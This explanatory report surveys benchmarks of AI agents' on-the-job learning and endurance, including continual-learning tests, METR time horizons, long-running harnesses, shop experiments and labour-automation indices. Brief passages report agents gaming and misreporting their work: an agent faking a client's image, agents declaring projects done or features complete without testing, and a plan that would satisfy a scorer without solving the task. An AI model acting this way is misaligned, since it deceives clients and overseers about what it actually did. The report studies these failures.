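### Puzzles that come back

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) compared agents with copies of themselves whose memory had been wiped. It used the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. The agent only has to work out the rule, which requires no professional knowledge.

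The agent faces 25 puzzles, each of which appears eight times with a new grid. A puzzle typically comes up a few times, disappears for about 30 turns and then returns. The agent can request up to eight demonstrations and submit up to eight wrong answers, and each uses one unit of a budget of 16. A failure counts as using the full budget. An agent that solves a puzzle after two demonstrations and one wrong answer has used 3/16, or 19%, of its budget. If it remembers the rule, it should use none of the budget the next time the puzzle appears.

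After these 200 turns, the researchers stopped all further learning and gave the agent two tests. One had 100 new grids for the 25 familiar puzzles, and the other had 100 puzzles it had never seen. They measured the share of spending that the agent saved compared with its wiped copy:

S = (U(wiped) − U(kept)) / U(wiped)

U is the average share of the budget used. Since the best possible spending is zero, S measures the same thing as the share gained.

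| Learner | Saved on familiar puzzles | Saved on unseen puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash, ordinary harness | 25% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, stored demonstrations only | 44% | −2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, told to keep programs | 74% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ordinary harness | −1% | −1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, stored demonstrations only | 37% | −1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, weights trained on GLM's replies | 57% | 29% |

With the ordinary harness, called prime-agent, both models did worse than a simple program that saved every demonstration and replayed it for free. The agents had information that puzzles would return and that demonstrations cost money, and GLM had written a rule for every puzzle. But the harness gave GLM only six stored entries at a time and chose them before the next puzzle was known, so GLM received the relevant rule only 40 of the 154 times a puzzle returned.

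The same test with GPT-6 Luna, a stronger model, revealed other faults. Prime-agent kept a note for later sessions only if the agent marked it as global, and the agent never did. Hermes-agent loaded its saved skills every time, but they contained general advice that didn't reduce spending. OpenClaw never moved anything into its long-term memory.

Telling the agents to record anything that might help made a clear difference only with prime-agent, where Luna then saved 42%. More specific instructions worked much better. The researchers told the agents to write a program that solves each puzzle, check it against the demonstrations, store it under that puzzle and run it when the puzzle returned. GLM then saved 74%, and Luna saved between 62% and 72% in all three harnesses. Qwen, the weakest model, benefited from these instructions only when GLM wrote its notes.

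If an agent writes a lesson as a program rather than as advice, it can test the lesson before saving it. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that kept its memory as prose and saved a lesson without such a test. The agent saw a bar on the screen and inferred that it had a limited number of moves. It filed this guess under "confirmed mechanics" and relied on it from then on. The researchers' later agents kept most of their memory as code.

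However, the instructions also told the agents what a good lesson looks like, which is part of what they were supposed to work out. Nobody could give the tax agent similar instructions for judging when a client is being evasive.

Notes and programs also did not measurably help with unseen puzzles, although these share many building blocks with the familiar ones. Only training the weights helped. After each round of puzzles, training made Qwen more likely to reply as GLM would have in the situations Qwen had reached. The trained model solved 47 to 52 of the 100 unseen puzzles, up from 13 to 26.

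Some of this improvement came from learning to use the harness, which had confused Qwen. Without the harness, the untrained model solved 31 unseen puzzles, so a fairer estimate of the improvement is about 20 puzzles. Qwen also learned by copying a stronger model, GLM, which had read the expert instructions. Lenton and colleagues tried methods without a teacher, including self-distillation, but these didn't work. The experiment shows that a model's weights can absorb a general skill from a short run of tasks, but not that an agent can teach itself one.

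The experiment has other limits. Most runs used fairly small models, and some of prime-agent's built-in skills, including one for refining its memory, failed to load. Lenton also works for a company that builds agent systems, though it made none of the three harnesses.

### Learning a hidden structure

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on more realistic work, with six tasks from fields such as programming, disease forecasting and sales. Each task is a sequence of problems with a hidden structure that the agent can discover as it works through them. The benchmark is separate from the similarly named CL-bench, which tests learning from a single context.

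In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar collection of product reviews. Column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it doesn't use. Halfway through, tables get new names and some columns change format, so part of what the agent has learned becomes false.

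The researchers ran every system with and without its history and calculated the share gained. They also report a reward score, which compares each system's results with those of GPT-5.4 without memory. The table shows some results, averaged over all six tasks.

| System | Share gained | Reward score | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 22.3% | $30.4 |
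| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | $38.6 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 15.1% | $18.3 |
| Full history in context, GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Notepad, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 3.5% | $31.5 |
| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 4.6% | $62.8 |

Every system in the table learned something, but even the best achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history in the context works better than dedicated memory systems. This holds for the notepad and for ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons. The evidence is less clear for Mem0, which retrieves stored facts. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained as much as the full history did for the same price, and both results have wide margins of error.

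Gain alone isn't enough to judge an agent. Sonnet gained 18.2% with the notepad but still did much worse than with its full history, because it started from a lower level. AI Engineer (2026) summarises a talk in which Asawa recommends looking at reward, gain and cost together, since an agent that learns a lot may still be worse than one that was good from the start.

Gains also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Claude Code gained 65.1% in sales prediction and 43.6% on the database, whereas the system with the highest overall gain learned almost nothing in the disease studies. Superficial correlations seemed to mislead every agent there, and none found the hidden structure that, according to the experts who checked the task, was present.

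Newer models seem to do better on the database task. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, reports that Sonnet 4.6 saved untested guesses, while Opus 5 was the first Claude model to check its rules before relying on them. Its memory files contained tested rules, earlier answers and warnings about traps. In the IT之家 figures mentioned earlier, Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without it. If the maximum score is 1, memory closed 53% of the gap to a perfect score.

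This result is the clearest sign that a leading model can learn from its own mistakes, and the comparison with the wiped copy makes it stronger evidence than a rising score alone would be. But the figures come from Anthropic's test of its own model on one task. They also can't be compared directly with the 43.6% for Claude Code, because the harness and settings may have differed. A database also suits this kind of learning, since an agent can check a guess about the price column by running another query.

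### Learning new things and keeping old ones

Asawa and colleagues also divided each system's gain into two parts. Stability is the gain on the first problem after the environment changes, when the agent can rely only on earlier knowledge. Plasticity is the gain on the problems that follow, when the agent also has feedback from the new environment.

A stable tax agent would begin the new tax year with useful habits from the last one, while a plastic one would quickly pick up the new rules. Sonnet with a notepad was the most stable system, but it adapted less well to new information. Claude Code and the agents with their full history adapted quickly. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost no stability, so their gains came mainly from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

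An agent may also get worse at old tasks without learning anything. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* tests what happens when a company keeps adding to the harness. Its 802 tasks come from two existing benchmarks and form 17 sequences. At each stage, the agent gets more tools, saved skills or specialist agents to delegate to, and keeps all those it already had.

In one set of tests, the agent got worse at earlier tasks even though it carried no experience forward and its weights stayed the same. The largest loss, a backward transfer of −34.7%, came from adding specialist agents. The agent then had to decide whether to delegate and to whom, which probably gave it more ways to go wrong. Adding tools creates a similar problem because the agent has to choose among them.

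In other tests, agents could update their memory, instructions or code as the harness grew. The results varied widely, and on one of the two source benchmarks, most of these methods did no better than agents that carried nothing forward. Methods that preserved old abilities often made agents worse at using new tools, and the reverse also happened.

This affects any attempt to measure learning in a real office. Over six months, the tax agent's firm will probably connect it to new software. If its work gets worse in June, the cause may be its notes, or it may have too many tools to choose from. Comparing it with a copy whose notes have been wiped can separate these causes only if the copy also uses the June harness.

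### Why some results are positive and others are not

The four benchmarks differ in what they can reveal.

| Benchmark | Wiped copy for comparison | Test of transfer | Test of retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Continual Learning Exam* | Not reported | New assignments in the same job, but only for agents that passed the earlier ones | No separate test |
| Continual-ARC, by Lenton and colleagues | Yes | 100 unseen puzzles | Familiar puzzles return after gaps |
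| Continual Learning Bench, by Asawa and colleagues | Yes | New problems with the same hidden structure | First problem after a change |
| EvoHarnessBench, by Salesforce Research | Agents that carry nothing forward | Tasks that use new capabilities | Old tasks with a larger harness |

AgentCL and PATH-Bench, both from 2026, also test agents with memory by rerunning a sequence of tasks or repeating an earlier task. Lenton and colleagues point out that these benchmarks use a fixed set of tasks that repeat unchanged, if they repeat at all, so an agent can appear to have learned a skill when it has only stored an answer.

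In the positive results, the agent met the same structure again, could check a lesson before saving it, and could see the lesson when it needed it. The GLM agent with its programs had all three advantages, as did Opus 5 in the database task. The ordinary harnesses in Continual-ARC usually lacked at least one. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 did well with their full history partly because nothing had to be selected in advance.

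The earlier studies by Tablan and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues also fit this pattern. In the first, corrections helped only with cases that came up again. In the second, the harness tested each skill before keeping it. Stronger models also seem better at deciding what to save, so some of the failures may disappear with newer models.

There is much weaker evidence that agents can transfer what they learn to new settings. Continual Learning Bench uses new problems, but within the same database or codebase. When Lenton and colleagues changed the puzzle itself, notes stopped helping. An agent might therefore learn where one client keeps its records and still be no better at taking on the next client.

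### From hours of tasks to months of work

Opus 5 took about 59 hours to complete the Continual Learning Exam with feedback, or half an hour per ladder. Continual-ARC has 200 turns, and the longest sequence described for Continual Learning Bench has 90 problems. These tests are not as short as they look, because agents work fast and 200 tasks might be a season's work for the tax agent. The tests differ from real jobs more in what happens during the tasks than in length.

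One is the size of the history. Keeping everything in the context worked well over tens of problems, but six months of the tax agent's work would not fit in any current context window. The agent would have to rely on the kinds of memory that did less well in these tests.

In all these benchmarks, the agent also finds out quickly how it did. In sales prediction, Sonnet's results improved by the third problem and then stayed about the same. It had learned how one simulated market behaves, which is closer to what a new employee learns in the first week than in the sixth month. By contrast, the support workers studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept improving for eight to ten months.

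A short test can also miss a slow decline. Lenton and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model worked through a stream of ARC-style puzzles and kept rewriting its memory. The memory helped at first but later made the model's results worse. If the researchers had stopped early, they would have reported a gain.

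## How long agents keep working and how they go wrong

An agent can learn from six months of work only if it can keep working that long without losing track of the job. The best-known measure of endurance is the time horizon, developed by the research organisation METR. It is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, such as 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human.

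### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. If several people succeed, it usually takes the geometric mean of their times, so a task that took one person 2 hours and another 8 counts as a 4-hour task. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write this curve is

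p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The 50% horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half, and b sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates for the first four models below. The last row comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report by The Decoder.

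| Model | 50% horizon | METR's confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes | Not given |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes | Not given |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (May 2026) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

METR had not added a newer model to this chart by mid-August. It estimated Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. If the model's 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, b is about 0.84, and the curve predicts success on 91% of one-hour tasks and 64% of eight-hour tasks.

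These horizons are averages over very different tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent spends working. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### Tasks for a newcomer

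METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. This makes it fair to compare a person with an agent, since both start without inside knowledge. METR therefore describes a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelance contractor, not for someone who already knows the project.

That difference is most of what the tax accountant gained between January and June. Suppose the restaurant group's return takes a newcomer ten hours but takes her two by June. An agent that completes it in half of its attempts has a ten-hour horizon on METR's scale, but it has matched only two hours of her work.

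METR also doesn't add separate tasks together. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. By the same rule, forty three-hour tax returns are a three-hour task done forty times. This rule is reasonable for measuring difficulty, but on-the-job learning happens from one return to the next. Since METR's runs are independent, an agent that improves over forty returns and one that doesn't could have the same time horizon.

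Agents do some learning within a long task. METR's typical example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent with a long horizon must use its recent experience this way, but it can forget everything once the task is over.

Real work also differs from these tasks in ways that have little to do with memory. According to METR's own list, cited in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, its tasks involve no other agents, seldom require careful use of a limited resource and rarely penalize a single mistake. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic scores.

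### Why values above 16 hours are unreliable

A model has to fail enough of METR's tasks for METR to estimate the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert. If a model completed three of those five, its true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 88%.

With so few failures, the result depends heavily on how METR fits the curve. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. Horizons well inside the suite's range are more stable. When METR enlarged the suite in January 2026 and remeasured 14 models, most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals.

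METR could add longer tasks, but a human expert already needs two working days for each attempt at a 16-hour task. To measure a six-month horizon the same way, METR would have to pay several people to spend six months each on the same project, and repeat this for every project in the suite.

Other estimates avoid this cost by extrapolating. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) describes a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, that puts the time horizon of the best available models at 30 to 40 hours. Todd started from Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, so his figure assumes that the old relationship between capability scores and time horizons still holds.

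### How errors add up

Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an agent's success might decline like a radioactive substance. If the agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its chance of finishing is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is again the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is then

h × log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32h

With h at 16 hours, the agent should complete tasks of about 5.2 hours 80% of the time and tasks of 14 minutes 99% of the time. If six months of work, about 1,000 hours, were a single task that any uncorrected mistake could ruin, the agent would have practically no chance of finishing it.

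If Mythos Preview failed at a constant hourly rate, its 80% horizon would be 0.32 of its 16-hour 50% horizon, or 5.2 hours. METR's estimate is 3.1 hours, or 0.19 of the 50% horizon. (Naam gives 4 hours, which is also below 5.2.) One possible reason is that some attempts fail regardless of task length, because the agent misunderstands the instructions or the task itself is broken. If 10% of attempts fail this way and the rest fail at 3.6% per hour, the model succeeds on 80% of 3.1-hour tasks and 50% of 16-hour tasks, matching METR's estimates.

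Differences between tasks would have the same effect. Suppose the agent has a failure rate of 0.5% per hour on half of all tasks, which suit it, and 16% per hour on the other half. Its overall success rate is again about 80% at 3.1 hours and 50% at 16 hours. The average failure rate among attempts that haven't failed yet falls over time, because the unsuitable tasks tend to fail early. An observer might think that the agent was learning as it worked, even though its failure rate on each task stayed the same.

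The gap could also be noise. The constant-failure model fits the 80% figure exactly if the true 50% horizon is 9.6 hours, which is within METR's interval.

Agents can also repair some of their mistakes. If an agent makes m serious mistakes per hour and repairs a share r of them, its failure rate is m(1 − r), and

h = 0.69 / (m(1 − r))

An agent that makes one serious mistake per hour must repair 95.7% of its mistakes to reach a 50% horizon of 16 hours, 97.8% to reach 32 hours, and 99.6% to reach 160 hours. Small gains in self-correction can therefore lengthen the horizon greatly. But the 80% horizon stays at 0.32 times the 50% horizon unless the agent gets better or worse at repairing mistakes during the task.

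The repair rate depends on whether the agent can notice its mistakes. A programming agent finds out within minutes that a test has failed. But if the tax agent enters the wrong year-end for the restaurant group, every later figure may look reasonable, and the agent could work for another ten hours without noticing the mistake.

### Success on real research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports how agents perform in the daily work of the company's own researchers, where tasks are not designed to be self-contained. Over the six months it covers, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated 4–8 hours involved at least one human intervention.

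In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reported a clear rise in estimated success:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges part of this rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over.

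Length explains only some of the failures. When tasks were twice as long, the success rate fell from 46% to 35%, whereas a constant failure rate would have lowered it to about 21%. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work, from 79% on tasks that involved monitoring a training run to 25% on tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

Naam uses these data and similar figures from Google to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do at work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure, which he adjusted upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, is about a twelfth of Mythos Preview's 80% horizon.

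The comparison supports his view that real work is harder for agents than the benchmark, but the exact ratio is less informative. METR timed people who were new to the task, whereas OpenAI estimated human times with an automated classifier, and the companies' researchers chose what to delegate. The gap may also exist because agents don't know things like why the team abandoned an earlier experiment, or because the code is difficult. OpenAI's intervention figure doesn't settle which, since it doesn't show whether agents needed the same help again a month later.

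More time and money don't always get an agent further. In an experiment covered by The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run on speeding up the training of a small language model. The best two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, sped it up by about 1.5% and 1%. METR estimates that people working on the same public project spend about $2,500 for each 1%, so $10,000 would buy roughly 4%, though it calls this estimate very uncertain. Two leading contributors to the project said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and an agent starting a fresh run doesn't have that experience.

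### How long runs go wrong

Anthropic's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* (November 2025) describes three common failures among agents asked to build software over many sessions. Some agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway, leaving broken code and no explanation for the next session. Others saw that earlier sessions had made progress and declared the whole project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without checking that they worked from start to finish.

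The tax agent could fail in the same ways. It might run out of context while changing the dentist's depreciation figures, so that in the next session it can't tell which of them are final. Or it might find 38 completed returns in a folder and report that the returns for all the individual clients are done, when there are 40 clients.

In Anthropic's solution, the feature list that its agents worked through one feature at a time also made it harder for them to declare the project finished too early. Every feature started out marked as failing, and a session could change that status only after testing the feature. If an agent had completed only 38 of 40 features, the list would still show the other 2 as failing.

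In later work, Anthropic used one agent to plan, another to build and a third to evaluate the result. With this setup, the agents produced complete applications over several hours. The evaluator can catch a mistake that the builder has wrongly judged acceptable.

Some of these failures disappear with newer models. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared the limit of its context window. The developers added context resets to the harness to prevent this, but found them unnecessary with Claude Opus 4.5.

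Two other failures can happen well before the agent stops. The agent may drift from its goal, for example by spending a day improving the layout of a return when the partner wanted it filed quickly. It may also repeat a step that has already failed, one of the lapses Wu and colleagues call behavioral state decay. Compaction makes both failures more likely when it removes the original instruction or the record of the failed attempt.

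### Ten days of research

*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer run, in which researchers at Salesforce gave an agent ten days to reproduce a published finding about reinforcement learning. The finding was that a model's training collapses if it learns from attempts by a version of itself that is too far out of date, and that a mathematical correction prevents the collapse.

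A clock woke the agent's main model, called the driver, 211 times during the campaign, about once an hour on average while the clock was running. Each time, the driver read the current state from files, decided what to do, and wrote the new state back before stopping. It could read at most 40 lines of any log or source file and had to leave the rest to cheaper worker models. The harness cleared the driver's context 47 times, and the driver resumed the work from its files each time.

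The agent succeeded. Training collapsed at both model sizes without the correction and remained stable with it. The campaign took about 40 experiments and used 2,215 of the 3,000 GPU-hours allowed.

A person checked in once a day, and the agent asked them 25 questions. The agent also had to set success criteria and stopping rules before each experiment. A separate model that had not seen the conversation reviewed the agent's plans and evidence 30 times and found seven critical problems. In one case, it found a way to satisfy the scoring program without solving the task.

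The agent also had an unusually clear target because it was reproducing a published result. If its training run had differed from the published one, it would have had reason to look for a mistake. A researcher with a new question has no published result to compare against.

The campaign offers some evidence that the agent improved as well as persisted. Three worker sessions had failed to find out why training the large model took 958 seconds per step. The driver then ranked six possible explanations and gave one worker new directions every half hour. The time per step fell to 180 seconds within a single session, and cheaper workers could then use the resulting recipe.

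Another lesson was harder to teach. A worker monitoring a job stopped before the job finished, which left expensive hardware idle. A rule against stopping early was added to every worker's instructions, but the same failure happened again. A check was then added to the harness to prevent a worker from stopping while its job was running, and the failure did not come back.

Nijkamp and colleagues call this accumulation rather than learning because no weights changed. It could count as learning under the wider definition used here, but they ran only one campaign and didn't compare the agent with a copy whose notes had been wiped, so they can't measure how much memory helped. They describe the campaign as an existence proof. It shows that an agent can carry a project through dozens of resets, but not how often it would succeed or whether the notes would help with a different project.

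### Rewriting software and running a shop

AI agents had an even clearer target in an 11-day port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, described the port in July 2026. In a port, the old program shows what the new one should do, and developers can often use existing tests to check it. The agents can make steady progress just by translating one part after another. To show that they had also learned, someone would have to compare their work on early and late parts of similar difficulty, or give some of the late parts to agents without the earlier experience.

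Running a shop is a harder test of endurance because the work never finishes and few programs can check whether a decision was right. In Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs released in 2025, an agent runs a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. A run can use more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more on average than the one human who tried, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Some agents wrongly treated an order as delivered and never recovered. These breakdowns didn't become more likely when the context window filled up, so running out of context probably wasn't the main cause.

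Anthropic and Andon Labs also let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked Claude into discounts. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claude agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

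The shop did much better in a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, and weeks with a loss became rare. But the shop's human supervisors had switched to newer models, added software for tracking customers and stock, and made the agent check prices and delivery times before it answered a request. The business improved mainly because they had learned what the agent needed. Customers could still persuade the agent to consider bad ideas. These trials used 2025 models, so current agents may well run a shop better, but higher profit from a newer model wouldn't show that an agent had learned from its own trading.

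### Training agents to keep going

Developers can also train a model before release to keep working for longer. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *KLong*, training a model with 106 billion weights on tasks that require an agent to reproduce the results of a machine learning paper. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours and doesn't fit in the context window.

They first trained the model to imitate records of thousands of attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The records were too long to use whole, so they were cut into overlapping pieces, each starting with the task and the agent's reading of the paper. For example, with pieces of 200 steps and an overlap of 50, a 700-step record would become five pieces, the first covering steps 1 to 200 and the second steps 151 to 350. The model learns to continue the work when it can see the original goal and the recent steps but not everything in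 between.

The second stage was reinforcement learning with time limits of two, then four, then six hours. Another model scored the result against a list of criteria, so an unfinished attempt could still earn partial credit. Starting with short limits gave the model useful feedback before it could handle the full task.

| Stage of training | Average score on PaperBench |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on agent tasks | 38.6 |
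| After imitating the split records | 55.9 |
| After reinforcement learning, 2-hour limit | 57.3 |
| After reinforcement learning, 4-hour limit | 58.7 |
| After reinforcement learning, 6-hour limit | 62.6 |

PaperBench tasks are the same kind that the model trained on. Most of the gain came from imitating Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the final score was still below that model's 69.8. The first stage also raised the average working time from 1.5 to 8.9 hours, which suggests that the model had been giving up or finishing too soon. The harness helped by blocking the command to end the task when the model issued it early.

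The gains from the reinforcement learning stage carried over only weakly to other work. The number of solved tasks rose from 304 to 314 out of 500 on a test of fixing software bugs, from 7 to 8 out of 48 on difficult command-line tasks, and from 15 to 23 out of 300 on a security test. Each of these differences is small enough to be due to chance.

KLong learned during training to work longer on a single paper. Its weights are fixed once it is in use, and each paper starts a new task, so reproducing nine papers doesn't help it with the tenth. Froger and colleagues (2026) report that agents become less reliable when their sessions are not reset between tasks, and propose reinforcement learning on sequences of tasks as a remedy. The tax agent's session can also be continued or reset after each return. If it continues, details from the restaurant group's return may end up in the dentist's. A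 reset removes those details, but it also removes any comment from the partner that the agent hasn't written down.

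## Whether missing on-the-job learning is what blocks the automation of professions

An agent that loses the partner's comments at every reset can still prepare tax returns, and a firm might well pay for them. It is less clear whether the agent could replace the accountant. Dwarkesh Patel thinks its inability to learn on the job is the main obstacle. His argument depends on three claims:

1. Professionals are valuable mainly because of the context and skill they build up over months in a job.
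2. AI agents can't build these up.
3. Better general ability doesn't make up for the lack of them.

If all three are true, companies can automate many tasks but few whole professions until agents learn on the job.

### How Patel's position has changed

Patel first made the argument in a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and co-write essays, and he rated their work five out of ten. The bigger problem was that they didn't improve. If he rewrote a few paragraphs of an essay, the model began to make good suggestions, but it lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. His human editors kept getting better because they noticed small things and thought about what the audience liked. He compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away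 after the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions.

Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped immediately, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts, as well as a competent manager could in a week. He gave the same odds that by 2032 it would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. Several months later, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel on the podcast about the bottleneck, according to Transformer.

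Patel (2025) pointed out in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies were paying to train models in specific skills, such as building financial models in Excel, which would be a waste of money if AI models were about to learn such skills on the job. His best example is a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only resembles one. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel replied that each lab prepares its slides differently and every job contains many such small tasks, so it makes no sense to build a training program for each. He wrote that nobody could automate "even a single job" by building in a fixed set of skills, and that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

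By June 2026 Patel had softened this position. *The data black hole at the center of AI* accepts that companies can train models on the common tasks of an accountant or analyst, however inefficiently, because they spread the cost over billions of sessions. How much work this leaves for people depends on the job. Patel thinks software engineers deal with unfamiliar problems every day, and he would bet that demand for them will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. This position is easier to defend, but it no longer implies that missing on-the-job learning blocks the automation of every profession.

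### Whether months of context are what agents lack

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay in 2025. He agreed that learning on the job is very useful and doubted that AI would automate most white-collar work without further progress. But he thought agents failed at most useful tasks for other reasons. At the time, they couldn't match a software engineer who had three hours for a task, and three hours is too short for months of experience to explain the difference. He blamed the models' poor skills as agents and their general confusion.

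Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* is a good test of his view because its projects require no history with the client. It describes 240 projects, such as floor plans, animated advertisements and data analyses, that freelancers had completed for pay. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its result with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

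*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) initially reported that the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects, or 6 in total. The agents failed almost all of the projects even though the work depended on hardly any workplace context, which supports Greenblatt's view. Scores have risen fast since then.

| Model | Automation rate | Who published the score |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, the first leader | 2.5% | The benchmark's developers |
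| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | The benchmark's developers |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | The benchmark's developers |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | The benchmark's developers |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | The benchmark's developers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21.3% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Anthropic |

*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) takes the last three scores from Anthropic's comparisons at the launch of Fable 5.2 in November. If those scores cover all 240 projects, Fable 5.2 succeeded on 99, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by one successful project.

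Some of the earlier rise came from a better setup. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, over 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their work. The spending limit also rose from $30 per project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, which is not far below the median freelancer's price. Scores also depend on who judges the work. An AI judge tested by the center gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human judges gave it 6.3%.

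Even so, the increase is too large for the setup alone to explain. The projects are self-contained, so on-the-job learning can't explain the low scores in 2025 or the rise. A large amount of paid work evidently depends on skills that developers can improve before release.

However, the index doesn't measure whether agents could hold a job. Its developers left out projects that involve direct contact with clients or need long-term evaluation, where context built up over months would matter most. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed this index and two similar tests. They expect scores to track real usefulness, but say that high scores wouldn't imply the full automation of digital professions because the tasks are too self-contained.

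### Why the causes of failure are hard to separate

To find out how much on-the-job learning matters, researchers would have to know how many failures come from missing context and how many from weak reasoning or poor use of tools. Scale Labs instead sorted the failures of early agents by symptom. It found poor quality in 45.6% of them, incomplete work in 35.7%, corrupt or wrong files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8% (a project can have several faults). The same symptom can have different causes. An agent that delivers an ugly house design may be bad at reasoning about space, unable to operate the design software, or unaware of what the client likes.

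The Center for AI Safety describes a bathroom redesign in which GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to fake the realistic picture the client wanted. The 3D software may have been too difficult for GPT-5.5, or it may have predicted that the fake would be accepted. More context about the client probably wouldn't have helped in either case.

The center also found that success rates don't fall on projects that take people longer, whereas they do in METR's time-horizon tests. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. This is evidence against the idea that agents fail mainly because they lose track of long jobs, but it doesn't show which skills they lack.

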